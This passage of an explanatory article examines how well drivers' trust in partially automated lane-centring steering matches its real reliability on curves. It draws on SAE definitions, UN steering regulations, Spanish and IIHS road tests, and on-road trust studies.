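# Driver trust in partially automated steering, and how curves and other road features affect it

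## What does it mean for a driver's trust in automated steering to be well calibrated?

Partial driving automation steers a car and controls its speed at the same time, while a human driver watches the road and stays responsible for the driving. Lane centring steers continuously to hold the car near the middle of its lane, and adaptive cruise control (ACC) controls speed and the gap to the car ahead. Researchers study drivers' trust in these systems because they are safe only if the driver steps in when they cannot cope. A driver who trusts the system too much may step in late or not at all, while one who trusts it too little will leave it switched off and get no benefit from it.

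The right amount of trust depends on the stretch of road, because automated steering works less well in some places, such as curves. *Driver Trust in Automated Driving Systems* (Stocker, 2022) gives the example of a production car whose system may switch off in a tight curve. The car then leaves its line, and the driver has only a short time to take over and steer it back.

Drivers are also about to use such systems on more kinds of road. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, reported that Mercedes-Benz would open an early-access programme in selected California cities in December 2026 for MB.Drive Assist Pro, a driver-assistance system for point-to-point trips.

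### What the driver does and what the car does

SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, numbered 0 to 5, according to who does which part of the driving. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) separates steering and speed control from noticing and responding to objects and events on the road. In partial automation, which is Level 2, the system steers and controls speed on a sustained basis, but it can recognise and respond to only some events, so the driver has to cover the rest. The driver also supervises the system, decides when to switch it on or off, and takes over the whole task immediately when necessary. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, summarises the driver's role as "You drive, you monitor" in its *Levels of Automation*.

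At Level 3 the system does all of the driving while it is on. Unlike a Level 2 driver, the person in the driver's seat does not have to watch the road. They must still be ready to respond when the system issues a request to intervene, and the system keeps driving for at least several seconds after that request. General Motors plans to introduce an "eyes-off" system on the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ, as Walford reported in *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ* (2026).

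For curves, the most important difference between Level 2 and Level 3 automation concerns the operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which the manufacturer designed the system. *Level 3 Automation Is Here*, an undated page by the transport consultancy Kittelson, lists the ODD of one Level 3 system, Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot. The car had to be travelling below 40 mph on certain divided highways with readable lane markings, in daylight and clear weather, away from junctions and roadworks. A Level 3 system has to monitor these kinds of limits and must not operate outside them. SAE International does not require this of Level 2 systems, so the driver may have to know whether a bend is too sharp for the lane centring.

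SAE International uses "system failure" to mean a malfunction. The term does not cover a temporary lapse by a Level 2 feature that comes from its inherent design limits. So a car that drifts wide on a bend its steering was never able to hold has not had a system failure, because it has worked as designed and the driver was supposed to be ready.

The levels of driving automation describe roles, and a driver who neglects their role still has it. In an interview with Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), the chair of the committee behind the levels rejected the popular label "Level 2-Plus", saying "There are no in-betweens!" In September 2026, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026) replaced the label "Partial Driving Automation" with a blunter description of driver support for steering and speed, "with continual driver supervision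 necessary".

Lane centring is easy to confuse with two older features, lane departure warning and lane keeping assistance. Lane departure warning alerts a driver whose car is leaving its lane but does not steer, while lane keeping assistance nudges the car back with a brief correction. SAE International leaves both outside its levels of automation because neither takes over any part of the driving on a sustained basis. Lane centring does, so it is a Level 1 feature by itself and makes a Level 2 system together with ACC, as the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* explains. If lane centring lapses, nobody is steering until the driver notices, whereas a driver whose lane departure warning fails to sound is still steering.

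Everyday usage is looser than this. Queensland Government's *Journey to driverless cars* gives lane keeping assist as an example of Level 1. A survey of people's trust in their "lane assist" may therefore collect opinions about quite different devices.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance is behaviour

Most research on the subject uses the definition in *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), in which trust is the attitude that an agent, either a person or a machine, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. A driver entering a bend with lane centring on is in such a situation, because the car might not hold its lane and the driver could be hurt if it doesn't.

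Lee and See argued that trust is an attitude, rather than a willingness to make oneself vulnerable or even the act of doing so, as other scholars had defined it. They used a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. The behaviour in this case is reliance, which for a Level 2 driver means switching the system on, watching the road less, or letting go of the wheel.

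Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, and things other than trust also affect reliance. Lee and See name workload, the operator's self-confidence, and the effort of switching the automation on. A driver who trusts the steering completely may still drive a winding road by hand for fun, and one who distrusts it may use it anyway because they are tired. Researchers who study a driver's gaze or hands are observing reliance, and they need a further argument to infer trust from it.

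People can rely on automation too much or too little. Misuse is relying on automation when it is not reliable enough. Lee and See's example is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to intervene after the automated navigation malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Disuse is rejecting automation that would have worked, as some paper-mill operators did with their automated controllers. On the road, misuse might be reading messages through a bend that the automated steering cannot follow, and disuse might be refusing to use lane centring after one bad experience on a country lane.

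Lee and See also divide the information people base their trust on into three kinds. Performance is what the automation does and has done, process is how it works, and purpose is why its designers built it. A driver with only performance information knows, for example, that the car stayed in its lane through the last ten bends. A driver who also knows that the steering depends on visible lane markings (process), or that the manufacturer intended it for motorways (purpose), can form a sensible expectation about a bend they have never driven.

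### Dispositional, situational and learned trust

Two drivers can trust the same car differently on the same bend. A common explanation splits trust into layers. Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in automated vehicles*, trace this scheme to earlier work by Hoff and Bashir.

- Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation. It is a fairly stable trait that exists before any contact with the system.
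- Situational trust is trust at one moment in one situation. It depends on the road, the weather, the car's behaviour there and the driver's own state, such as self-confidence.
- Learned trust comes from knowledge of the particular system. Its initial form rests on manuals, media and other people's stories; its dynamic form grows and shrinks with use.

Lee and See tentatively suggest that people with a trusting disposition may be better at adjusting their trust to what automation can do. In one experiment they review, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability was constant, while low scorers detected 18.7%. The evidence they review does not support the idea that trusting people are the ones who misuse automation.

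Walker and colleagues complain that researchers use two of the layers, "situational" and "learned" trust, interchangeably, which has confused the literature. They prefer to separate what a driver expects before using a system from what the driver adjusts while using it. The objection is fair, and it matters particularly on curves. A driver who trusts the steering less in a bend may be reacting to that bend, for example by getting nervous when the car is close to the line, or may have a settled opinion about bends in general. Researchers cannot tell which from a single rating taken in the curve.

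Walker and colleagues also argue that distance driven is a poor measure of experience, and that the number of different situations a driver has encountered is a better one. On this view, a driver who has watched the car hold its lane through wide motorway curves a thousand times is still inexperienced. They cite an on-road study of adaptive cruise control (ACC), which controls speed but not steering. In it, 15 first-time users read the owner's manual and then drove a set route ten times over two months. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth. Their understanding of the system no longer included limitations they had read about but never encountered on the road.

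### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Calibration is how closely a person's trust matches what the automation can do. Trust that exceeds the automation's capability is overtrust and may lead to misuse, while trust that falls short of it is undertrust, or distrust in Lee and See's wording, and may lead to disuse. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. It is poor when a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust.

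An invented example shows how the two come apart; the figures describe no real car. Suppose that a system handles 99% of straight road segments and 60% of sharp curves, where "handles" means that it keeps the car in its lane without the driver's help. One segment in ten is a sharp curve. Over the whole road the system handles

0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 60% = 95.1%

of segments. In every 1,000 segments the driver has to step in 49 times, and 40 of those occasions fall on the 100 sharp curves.

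The table shows four hypothetical drivers' trust as the percentage of segments they expect the system to handle. The last three columns give trust minus capability, in percentage points.

| Driver | Trust on straights | Trust on sharp curves | Error on straights | Error on sharp curves | Error on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same trust everywhere | 95% | 95% | −4 | +35 | −0.1 |
| Slightly wary of curves | 99% | 90% | 0 | +30 | +3 |
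| Wary of everything | 59% | 20% | −40 | −40 | −40 |
| Matched | 99% | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first driver's trust is almost exactly right on average but 35 points too high on curves. A questionnaire that measured only overall trust would miss this error, which leaves the driver badly unprepared for four-fifths of the occasions that call for a takeover. The second driver trusts the system less on curves, but only by 9 points, while capability falls by 39. A study that tested only for a difference in trust would detect the drop but not that it is too small. The third driver has perfect resolution but very poor calibration, and probably leaves the system off.

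Specificity describes what a person's trust applies to. Functional specificity means trusting each function separately. A driver who trusts the lane centring because ACC has braked smoothly for months lacks it. Temporal specificity means that trust reflects moment-to-moment changes in capability, including those caused by a change of setting. The first driver in the table lacks temporal specificity because they have one opinion of the steering for the whole journey.

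A driver who simply keeps a tally of how often the car copes will arrive at about 95% and apply that figure everywhere. A driver who has used the system only on straight roads will expect 99%, which is 39 points too high on the first sharp curve, where the true figure is 60%. The first few curves may not correct this expectation. If each is an independent trial, the chance of getting through the first two without trouble is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%.

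The example is simplified in that it puts trust and capability on the same scale. Real studies mostly measure trust with questionnaires, and nobody can say which score on a seven-point scale corresponds to a system that handles 60% of sharp curves. Walker and colleagues argue that assessing whether trust fits the situation offers more insight than trying to measure the match objectively. That seems too pessimistic about resolution, which is easier to test than calibration. Without a common unit, researchers can still check whether trust drops where the system gets worse, but it is much harder to show that trust drops far enough.

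### How engineers measure a bend

To compare trust with capability on curves, researchers have to report how sharp the curves were, and they use several measures. The simplest is curve radius, the radius of the circle the bend follows. A smaller radius means a sharper bend.

American sources often give a curve's degree of curvature instead of its radius. This is the number of degrees the road turns in 100 feet of arc, so a sharper bend has a larger degree of curvature but a smaller radius. A circle of radius R has a circumference of 2πR and turns through 360 degrees, so a road that turns D degrees in 100 feet has a radius of 36,000 / (2πD), or about 5,730 / D feet.

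The curvature change rate (CCR) of a stretch of road is its total change of direction per kilometre, measured in gon (400 gon make a full circle). Left and right turns both add to the total, so a two-kilometre road with one left-hand bend of 60 gon and one right-hand bend of 40 gon has a CCR of 50 gon per kilometre. Inside a single bend of constant radius, the CCR is about 63,700 divided by the radius in metres.

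| Degree of curvature | Radius in feet | Radius in metres | CCR within the bend (gon/km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1° | 5,730 | 1,746 | 36 |
| 3° | 1,910 | 582 | 109 |
| 6° | 955 | 291 | 219 |
| 10° | 573 | 175 | 365 |

None of these measures includes speed, which matters just as much to the steering. The sideways acceleration in a bend is the square of the speed divided by the radius, so a car that takes the same curve twice as fast undergoes four times the acceleration.

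CCR is an average, so over a longer stretch it can be the same for two very different roads. A kilometre of road that turns through 100 gon might be one steady, gentle bend with a radius of 637 metres, or it might be almost all straight, with a single right-angled corner that has a radius of 50 metres and is less than 80 metres long. A lane-centring system could easily cope with the first road but leave the lane on the second.

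## How reliable is automated steering on curves?

Reliability depends mostly on how sharp the bend is and how fast the car takes it. Even a lane-centring system from 2017 could handle the gentle bends on motorways. On two-lane rural roads, the cars researchers have tested often stopped steering at speeds that human drivers find ordinary.

### What makes a bend difficult

Most lane-centring systems find the lane by its painted lines. García, Camacho-Torregrosa and Padovani Baez (2020), in *Examining the effect of road horizontal alignment on the speed*, tested a 2017 BMW that does this with two video cameras behind the rear-view mirror. On a straight road the lines stay in front of the cameras, but on a bend of radius R, the lane at a distance d ahead is about d²/2R to one side. If R is 300 metres, the lane 50 metres ahead is about 4 metres to one side, which is more than its own width, and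 at 100 metres it is about 17 metres to one side. A hedge, barrier or another vehicle on the inside of the bend can then hide the lane from the cameras.

A system's preview distance is the length of road it can detect and plan for. At 90 km/h a car covers 50 metres in two seconds, so a system with a 50-metre preview has two seconds to estimate how sharply the road turns and start steering. A shorter preview also leaves less painted line from which to estimate the curvature.

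Hills also shorten the preview. After road tests, the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2018) explained that as a car comes over a crest, the road beyond drops out of the cameras' view. *A Bayesian approach to planning support on two-lane rural roads* (López, Moll and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier field test in which a Level 2 car had difficulty on crests where the gradient changed by one percentage point or more every 30 metres.

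Worn or missing markings can stop the cameras from detecting the lane on any road, but on a bend the car cannot carry straight on until the lines reappear. López and colleagues also cite an experiment by Pappalardo and others in which curvature, road markings and rain significantly affected how likely lane support systems were to fail.

Even a system that detects a bend perfectly must turn the car sharply enough to follow it. A 300-metre bend at 90 km/h (25 metres per second) requires a sideways acceleration of 25² / 300, or about 2.1 m/s². If the steering supplies only 1.4 m/s², roughly what the BMW produced at that radius, the car drifts towards the outside of the bend with an acceleration of 0.7 m/s². A 1.8-metre-wide car that starts in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres to spare on each side, so it reaches the line in about 1.6 seconds. If the steering cuts out completely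 and the wheels straighten, it reaches the line in 0.9 seconds.

### The legal limits on sideways acceleration

Regulators also limit how hard automated steering may turn a car. UN Regulation No 79 covers steering equipment in Europe and many other places, and the Australian Government's *Australian Design Rule 90/01* reproduces its text. Under the regulation, each manufacturer declares a maximum sideways acceleration for its lane centring. In bends where the sideways acceleration is below that maximum, the system must keep the car from crossing a lane marking.

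For passenger cars, the declared figure cannot exceed 3 m/s² at any speed. The regulation also sets a very low minimum: zero up to 60 km/h, 0.5 m/s² from 60 to 100 km/h, 0.8 m/s² from 100 to 130 km/h, and 0.3 m/s² above 130 km/h. Dividing the square of the speed by the minimum gives the radius of the sharpest bend an approved car must be able to hold on a flat road.

| Speed | Sharpest bend if the manufacturer declares 3 m/s² | Sharpest bend if it declares the minimum |
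|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 93 m radius | none required |
| 80 km/h | 165 m | 988 m |
| 100 km/h | 257 m | 1,543 m |
| 120 km/h | 370 m | 1,389 m |

At 80 km/h, one approved car may have to hold a bend six times as sharp as another must. Manufacturers report their figure to the technical service that tests the car for approval, and few drivers are likely to know it.

Two other limits keep the driver in control. Sideways acceleration may not increase faster than 5 m/s³, averaged over half a second, so a car needs about 0.6 seconds to go from driving straight to a turn with 3 m/s² of sideways acceleration. The driver must also be able to override the steering with a force of no more than 50 newtons, about the weight of a 5-kilogram bag.

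When a bend demands more than the declared figure and the driver is not steering, the system has to keep assisting. It must also give a visual warning and a sound or vibration once a front tyre starts to cross the line, but by then the car is already leaving its lane. On the 300-metre bend, the car could drift outwards for 1.6 seconds before the regulation requires any warning.

In 2020 AVERE, a European association for electric vehicles, proposed raising the limit on lateral acceleration to 4 m/s² at 60 km/h, falling to 3 m/s² at 80 km/h, except in heavy rain or near-freezing temperatures, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79*. At 60 km/h, this would have let a car steer through a bend with a radius of 69 metres instead of 93. France, the UK and the European Commission supported a revised version in 2021. The Netherlands opposed it because it could lead to overreliance and to confusion about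 what mode the car was in, and the working group put the proposal on hold, GlobalAutoRegs reports. The Dutch objection makes sense if drivers who see a car handle more bends come to expect it to handle all of them.

### The speed at which one car stopped coping

García and colleagues measured the highest speed at which a BMW 520d could take a curve without its steering assistance dropping out, which they called the "automated speed". Between May and July 2017, they drove more than 2,000 km on motorways and rural roads around Valencia, Spain, covering 178 curves (counting a curve driven in both directions twice). On each curve, they started at the speed engineers would have designed it for, changed speed in steps of 10 km/h, then narrowed the result to within 2 km/h. This took more than ten passes per curve on average.

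They discarded the results where something other than the bend had clearly interfered, such as a crest or a slip road, or where the system had already dropped out before the curve. This left 132 valid values. For curves with a radius R of up to 901.7 metres, the best-fitting formula for the automated speed in km/h was

16.36 + 0.2299R − 0.0001274R².

For wider curves, the speed was set at 120 km/h. The formula accounts for 84% of the variation between curves. On curves with a radius below 170 metres, the steering assistance did not work, even below 50 km/h.

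For a radius of 300 metres, the formula gives 16.36 + 68.97 − 11.47, or about 74 km/h. At that speed, which is 20.5 metres per second, the sideways acceleration is 20.5² / 300, or 1.4 m/s². The table shows the same calculation for other curves.

| Radius | Automated speed | Sideways acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 57 km/h | 1.3 m/s² |
| 300 m | 74 km/h | 1.4 m/s² |
| 450 m | 94 km/h | 1.5 m/s² |
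| 600 m | 108 km/h | 1.5 m/s² |
| 900 m | 120 km/h | 1.2 m/s² |

The last column hardly changes, so the BMW's automated steering seems to have dropped out at a roughly constant sideways acceleration, about half of what Regulation 79 allows. The figure at 900 metres may be lower only because the researchers could not test far above the speed limit. A limit built into the software could explain this pattern, but so could the shorter time a faster car has to find the markings.

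García and colleagues compared the highest speed at which the system could steer through a curve with the 85th-percentile speed on Spanish rural roads. This is the speed that 85% of drivers stay at or below when traffic does not hold them up. On curves with a radius below about 450 metres, the 85th-percentile driver was faster than the system could manage. On curves with a radius below 550 metres, the system's highest speed was even lower than the speed engineers had designed the road for. A driver who set the car to a normal rural speed would therefore lose the assistance on many bends.

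The researchers checked this on 5.5 km of the CV-50, a two-lane road with 11 curves and a 90 km/h limit. The formula predicted that the system would fail at the speed limit on four of the curves in one direction and five in the other. When they drove the road at 90 km/h, the assistance was not working 35% of the time, and it worked on the curves where they expected it to.

This experiment measured when the assistance was available, not whether the car would have stayed in its lane alone. A driver steered throughout, and the researchers judged the system by a dashboard symbol that turned from green to orange when the system could no longer track the markings or process its sensor data. They classed the BMW's feature as lane keeping assistance, although IIHS tested the same "Driving Assistant Plus" package and counted it among systems that centre the car. The exact speeds apply only to this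 car, but anyone with a car and a camera can use the method to test other systems, even when the manufacturer keeps the software secret.

García and colleagues also proposed a Level of Service for Automated Driving, which would grade each road for each type of car by how often the system would disengage. An A road would have no disengagements, a B road one every 30 minutes, a C road one every 20, a D road one every 10 and an E road one every 5. On an F road, the system would disengage along almost the whole route. At 90 km/h the CV-50 stretch takes less than four minutes, so four or five failures would put it well below an E. The car's navigation system could work out the grade from a detailed map and show it before the driver switches the automation on.

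These grades would measure convenience better than safety. The researchers point out that drivers would probably steer for themselves on a road where the system keeps dropping out. They worry more about roads with only a few difficult bends, because drivers would want to use the automation there and would not expect to lose it. A B road could therefore surprise more drivers than an F road, despite its better grade. A warning before each difficult bend would fix this problem, which a single grade for the whole road cannot do.

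### From single bends to whole roads

López and colleagues, from the same research group as García, studied how much of a rural road a car can steer along before it hands back control. In July 2023 and February 2024, they drove two cars with lane centring, a 2018 Audi Q2 and a 2022 Volkswagen Tiguan, at the posted speed limit on three two-lane roads near Valencia. The roads totalled 159 km, counting both directions. The researchers divided them into 33 segments, each with a fairly steady curvature change rate (CCR), and calculated the share of each segment's length over which the automation stayed on.

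On most segments it stayed on for more than 90% of the way. Their statistical model shows how this changes as the road gets twistier:

| CCR of the segment | Number of segments | Estimated share with automation on |
|---|---|---|
| Below 100 gon/km | 17 | above 90% |
| 100 to 250 gon/km | 11 | 60% to 90% |
| Above 250 gon/km | 5 | below 50% |

Above a curvature change rate (CCR) of 400 gon/km, the estimate falls below 25% (95% credible interval 13% to 37%). CCR was the only feature with a clear effect. Longer straights, wider average radii and gentler crests seemed to help, but the results were also consistent with no effect.

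The steep fall on the twistiest roads is based on only two of the 33 segments, the ones with a CCR above 400 gon/km, which total 3 km. The result is still easy to believe, because the rules and the cars' settings make it almost unavoidable. The automation in both cars stayed on only at 65 km/h or more. At 65 km/h, the 3 m/s² limit on lateral acceleration corresponds to a radius of about 109 metres. On a sharper bend, a car that slows enough to stay within the limit falls below the automation's minimum speed. The twistiest segment in the study is sharper than that on average, with a radius of 101 metres.

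Its estimates may well be too favourable for ordinary roads. The road markings were generally good, and the researchers excluded disengagements that they suspected poor markings had caused. García and colleagues had also excluded failures that clearly had other causes. These exclusions are the right way to isolate the effect of curves, but a driver on a wet road with faded lines faces all of these causes together.

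López and colleagues consider the middle range, from 100 to 250 gon/km, the most dangerous. They argue that the automation works there most of the time, so drivers trust it and are unprepared when it stops working. On twistier roads, they argue, drivers have little trust in it and should steer themselves. This is plausible and resembles García's worry about roads with only a few difficult bends, but the study did not measure trust, and one person with five years' experience of Level 2 cars did all the driving.

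### How much cars differ

The Spanish studies measured whether the automation stayed on, while IIHS looked at where the car went. In 2018, IIHS published tests of five cars on open roads in Virginia, with up to six valid runs on each of three bends and three hills. The bends had radii of 1,300 to 2,000 feet (about 400 to 610 metres), so they were gentler than many on country roads.

| Car | Stayed in lane on bends | Touched the line | Crossed the line | System switched off | Stayed in lane on hills |
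|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 Tesla Model 3 | 18 of 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 of 18 |
| 2016 Tesla Model S | 17 of 18 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 of 18 |
| 2017 Mercedes-Benz E-Class | 9 of 17 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 15 of 18 |
| 2018 Volvo S90 | 9 of 17 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 9 of 16 |
| 2017 BMW 5-series | 3 of 16 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 0 of 14 |

These results are old, and the software has changed a great deal since, but they show how much cars of the same period could differ. The best car stayed in its lane on every bend, while the worst did so on fewer than one in five.

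The cars also failed in different ways. The BMW usually switched its steering off, while the Volvo crossed the line eight times with its steering still on. A driver watching the dashboard might notice that the BMW's steering had stopped but would get no such sign from the Volvo. Counting disengagements, as the Spanish researchers did, would miss all of the Volvo's failures on bends.

The Model S makes it hardest for a driver to know how much to trust the steering. It made an error on only one of its 18 runs through bends, but on hills it swerved left and right as the system tried to locate its lane, and it regularly veered into the next lane or onto the shoulder. It rarely warned the driver to take over. A driver who had learned to trust it on bends would have trusted it far too much at the top of a hill.

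IIHS did not give the speeds of its runs, so the BMW's result is hard to compare with García's. By García's formula, the car would have reached its limit on the sharpest of these bends at about 54 mph. If IIHS drove at 55 mph, a common speed on American rural roads, the many disengagements would be expected.

### How much newer systems have improved

López and colleagues made the most direct comparison of older and newer cars and found only a small difference. The 2022 Tiguan slows down for difficult stretches of road, unlike the 2018 Audi, but the two cars did not differ significantly in how much of each segment they covered with the automation on. The Tiguan did slightly better on the twistiest segments, above about 300 gon/km, but there were only four of these, and the researchers warn against generalizing from two models. The gap between the best and worst cars in the 2018 IIHS tests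 was much larger, so a car's make and model may predict its performance on bends better than its age does.

Slowing down should help a great deal, because a car that brakes from 90 to 74 km/h before a 300-metre bend needs about a third less sideways acceleration, without any stronger steering. The Tiguan's 65 km/h minimum may have cancelled out some of this benefit on the sharpest bends, since the automation switches off below that speed.

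UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) came into force in September 2024 and covers systems that combine steering and speed control. It keeps the ceiling of 3 m/s² for cars but requires a system to be able to adapt its speed to the curvature of the road. When a system detects that it is approaching one of its limits, it must alert the driver "with appropriate lead time", whereas Regulation 79 requires a warning only at the lane marking. The system must also avoid a sudden loss of steering support if the car starts to cross the marking.

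These are improvements on paper, but a system can give advance notice only of limits that it can detect, and this matters on bends. The regulation lets a manufacturer declare a limit that its system cannot detect, if it can justify to the approval authority why this is safe. A car that reads the curve from a map could slow down and warn the driver well before the bend, while one that relies on its cameras might not detect the problem until halfway round.

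Drivers in the UK can now use hands-free systems on motorways, as McNamara reported in *Hands-free assisted driving megatest* in November 2026. But motorways have the gentlest bends of any fast road, and García and colleagues concluded that even their 2017 BMW could operate on the better ones. Approval for hands-free driving on motorways is therefore weak evidence that a car can steer through a sharp bend on a country road. Measurements on country roads remain rare. In 2026, López and colleagues described their dataset, collected with cars from 2018 and 2022, as one of the first on-road datasets to link Level 2 disengagements on rural roads to the shape of the road.

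Better steering may also make the remaining failures more dangerous. García and colleagues argue that drivers stay alert when automated steering often disengages, because they expect it to disengage again. Drivers become less attentive the longer the car goes without trouble, so a more capable system could be less safe while it still needs a driver to step in. UNECE gives a similar reason for requiring cars to monitor their drivers. Whether the argument holds on curves depends on whether drivers can tell which curves their car will handle.

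## Do drivers say they trust automated steering less on curves?

Drivers' answers depend on how researchers ask the question. In the most detailed on-road study, drivers rated the automation about the same on a curvy road as on a highway. But just after driving cars that sometimes left their lane on tight bends, people said they trusted such cars on a curve far less than before.

### Ratings on a curvy Dutch road

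In *On-road trust and perceived risk in Level 2 automation*, Stapel, Gentner and Happee (2022) had 30 people, 18 of whom had used ACC before, drive a 2020 Toyota Corolla along an 83 km route near Delft and Rotterdam, partly by hand and partly with ACC and lane centring. The Corolla's lane centring only nudges the car towards the middle of the lane and cannot keep it there without the driver's continuous help. If the system detects no steering from the driver, the car starts to swerve and the system eventually switches off.

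The route began on a quiet highway, continued on a busy one with three to five lanes each way, and ended on a curvy road with an 80 km/h limit. The curvy road had one 2.6-metre-wide lane in each direction, which leaves 40 centimetres on each side of a 1.8-metre-wide car. It also had roundabouts, where the researchers encouraged participants to drive without the automation.

Every 40 seconds, an experimenter in the back seat asked the driver to rate their trust in the situation from 1 to 10. When the automation was on, the driver also rated their trust in the automation. The researchers converted both ratings to percentages of the scale.

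Road type affected trust in the situation (p = .007, so differences this large would be very unlikely if road type made no difference). The significant difference was between the quiet highway, at 84.9%, and the busy one, at 82.1%, about a quarter of a point on the 10-point scale. Trust on the curvy road differed from trust on the quiet highway by 1.8 percentage points, which could easily be chance (p = .239).

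Road type had no significant effect on trust in the automation (p = .408) or on the risk drivers reported by squeezing a sensor with their thumb. After the drive, participants said they were generally comfortable using both systems on curvy roads, but less comfortable in unstable traffic and on roundabouts. They switched ACC off more often on the curvy road, which the researchers attributed to the roundabouts.

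If the lane centring worked less well on the curvy road, these ratings show poor resolution, because trust did not fall with capability. Stapel and colleagues did not measure how well it worked, so the drivers may have been right to rate it the same everywhere. Toyota funded the research and employed one of the three researchers.

### Trust in the car or in oneself

With the automation on, drivers' trust in the situation averaged 83.7% and their trust in the automation 75.4%. Stapel and colleagues think the difference probably reflects drivers' confidence in themselves. Someone who doubts the car could take a bend alone can still feel safe with their own hands on the wheel. The researchers also suggest another explanation, that drivers found highway traffic predictable.

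The gap between the two ratings was 5.6 points on the busy highway, 7.8 on the quiet one and 11.4 on the curvy road, so drivers may have relied more on themselves and less on the car where the road was twisty. This is the only sign in the study that curves affected trust in the steering, and it is weak. The gap varied significantly across the three roads (p = .018), but the researchers did not report whether it differed significantly between the curvy road and the quiet highway.

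### Disagreements over steering, and what the body showed

Steering conflicts between drivers and the lane centring occurred 3.1 times a minute, or about twice between one rating and the next. The rate did not differ significantly between roads. Drivers who had more of these conflicts did not report less trust after the drive; the correlation was slightly positive and not significant (r = .22, p = .316).

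Stapel and colleagues suggest that all the drivers had so many disagreements that a few more made no difference. Alternatively, the disagreements may have had little to do with trust. A driver who likes to keep away from oncoming traffic in a bend will steer against the lane centring even without expecting it to fail. Drivers reported risk in only 2.9% of the disagreements, which fits this explanation.

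The researchers also measured heart rate, pupil size and skin conductance, which rises with sweating, as signs of perceived risk. Only 5 of 13 measures differed between conditions, and not consistently. Heart rate fell by 1.2 beats per minute from the quiet highway to the busy one and by another 0.8 on the curvy road, although anxiety should have raised it. Drivers probably got used to the drive, since the roads almost always came in the same order.

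Skin conductance did better when the researchers averaged it over many events, such as hard braking or moments when drivers reported risk, but fewer than half of the individual events stood out from ordinary variation. A neural network trained on ten-second samples of all three signals recognised 58.6% of risky events but raised a false alarm in 36.3% of uneventful periods. The researchers concluded that these signals are not specific enough to monitor perceived risk in real time.

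The thumb ratings used to train the network may be part of the problem. Fifteen participants sometimes forgot to squeeze the sensor, 15 sometimes squeezed it late, and only eight had no difficulty. The physiological results therefore cannot show whether drivers felt uneasy on bends without reporting it.

### Two field tests that did not compare trust on bends and straights

Morales-Alvarez, Smirnov and colleagues (2020), in *Vehicle Automation Field Test*, concluded the opposite, that drivers trust automation less in more challenging road conditions such as curves. Their evidence is thin. They analysed data from 13 drivers on a closed track in Germany, in a research car that kept its lane at 60 km/h. Each driver let go of the wheel and either did nothing else, read tongue twisters aloud from a phone, or typed them. Twenty seconds later, the car told them to take over.

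The drivers rated their trust for each task, not for each part of the track. Eleven of the 13 trusted the system when they had no other task, six when they were reading and three when they were typing. The claim about curves is based on where the drivers looked. They glanced up from the phone more often as the car approached a curve, which was interpreted as concern about the steering. The researchers published a chart of this increase but no statistical test.

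The researchers' own results cast doubt on the idea that looking up more before a curve means trusting the car less. Drivers looked up less when typing than when reading, which the researchers took to mean that they were absorbed in the task and trusted the car. But fewer drivers said they trusted the car when typing than when reading, so looking up less did not go with more reported trust.

In a follow-up, *Real-World Evaluation of the Impact of Automated Driving System Technology*, Morales-Alvarez, Marouf and colleagues (2021) tested 14 drivers in a 2020 Toyota RAV4 fitted with openpilot, an open-source driving system. The track was a straight 645-metre stretch, so the experiment did not test the effect of curves. Drivers doing a visual task on a phone looked up at the road about 40% more often at 50 km/h than at 30 km/h, but speed had no significant effect on how much they said they trusted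 the car.

The 2021 paper cites the 2020 test as showing that road features affect trust in automation. That claim warrants caution, because neither experiment compared drivers' stated trust on curves and on straight sections of road.

### Asking about a curve directly

*Changes in Trust after Driving Level 2 Automated Cars* (Walker, Boelhouwer and colleagues, 2018) provides better evidence that curves lower trust. The participants were 106 employees of the Dutch ministry of infrastructure who had never been in a Level 2 car. Each drove for about 20 minutes on a motorway, an urban road and a rural road, trying two cars from a set of 2016 Teslas, Mercedes and Volvos.

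The participants filled in a questionnaire before the drive, just after it and two weeks later. For each of 12 situations, described with a picture, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the system to handle it without their taking over.

| When asked | Following a car and keeping the lane in average highway traffic | Approaching a curve on the highway | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the drive | 4.21 | 3.63 | 0.58 |
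| Just after | 4.62 | 2.81 | 1.81 |
| Two weeks later | 4.43 | 2.52 | 1.91 |

Before driving, people trusted the cars somewhat less on curves than in ordinary traffic. Afterwards the difference was three times as large, because trust in ordinary lane keeping rose while trust on curves fell. The cars occasionally strayed out of their lane on tight curves, and most participants experienced this. Their trust therefore moved in the right direction in both situations, as good resolution requires.

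The drive may not explain the whole change in ratings, because participants also heard a presentation on partial automation, and an expert in the passenger seat explained each car's functions. Walker and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of the driving from those of the instruction. People who have just heard an expert describe a car's limits may also rate it lower on a questionnaire without feeling any different on the next curve.

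In the IIHS study *Driver acceptance of partial automation after a brief exposure* (Reagan, Cicchino and Kidd, 2020), volunteers drove five cars with partial automation. The volunteers were 20 of the researchers' co-workers, according to CollisionWeek's *IIHS Study Sees Lane-Centering Problems Limiting Drivers’ Acceptance of Automated Systems* (2019). They trusted lane centring significantly less than ACC in four of the five cars. Some of them also recorded moments when they felt uncomfortable, and most of these involved lane centring that had trouble with common road features, such as hills and intersections.

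### Road layout or general attitude?

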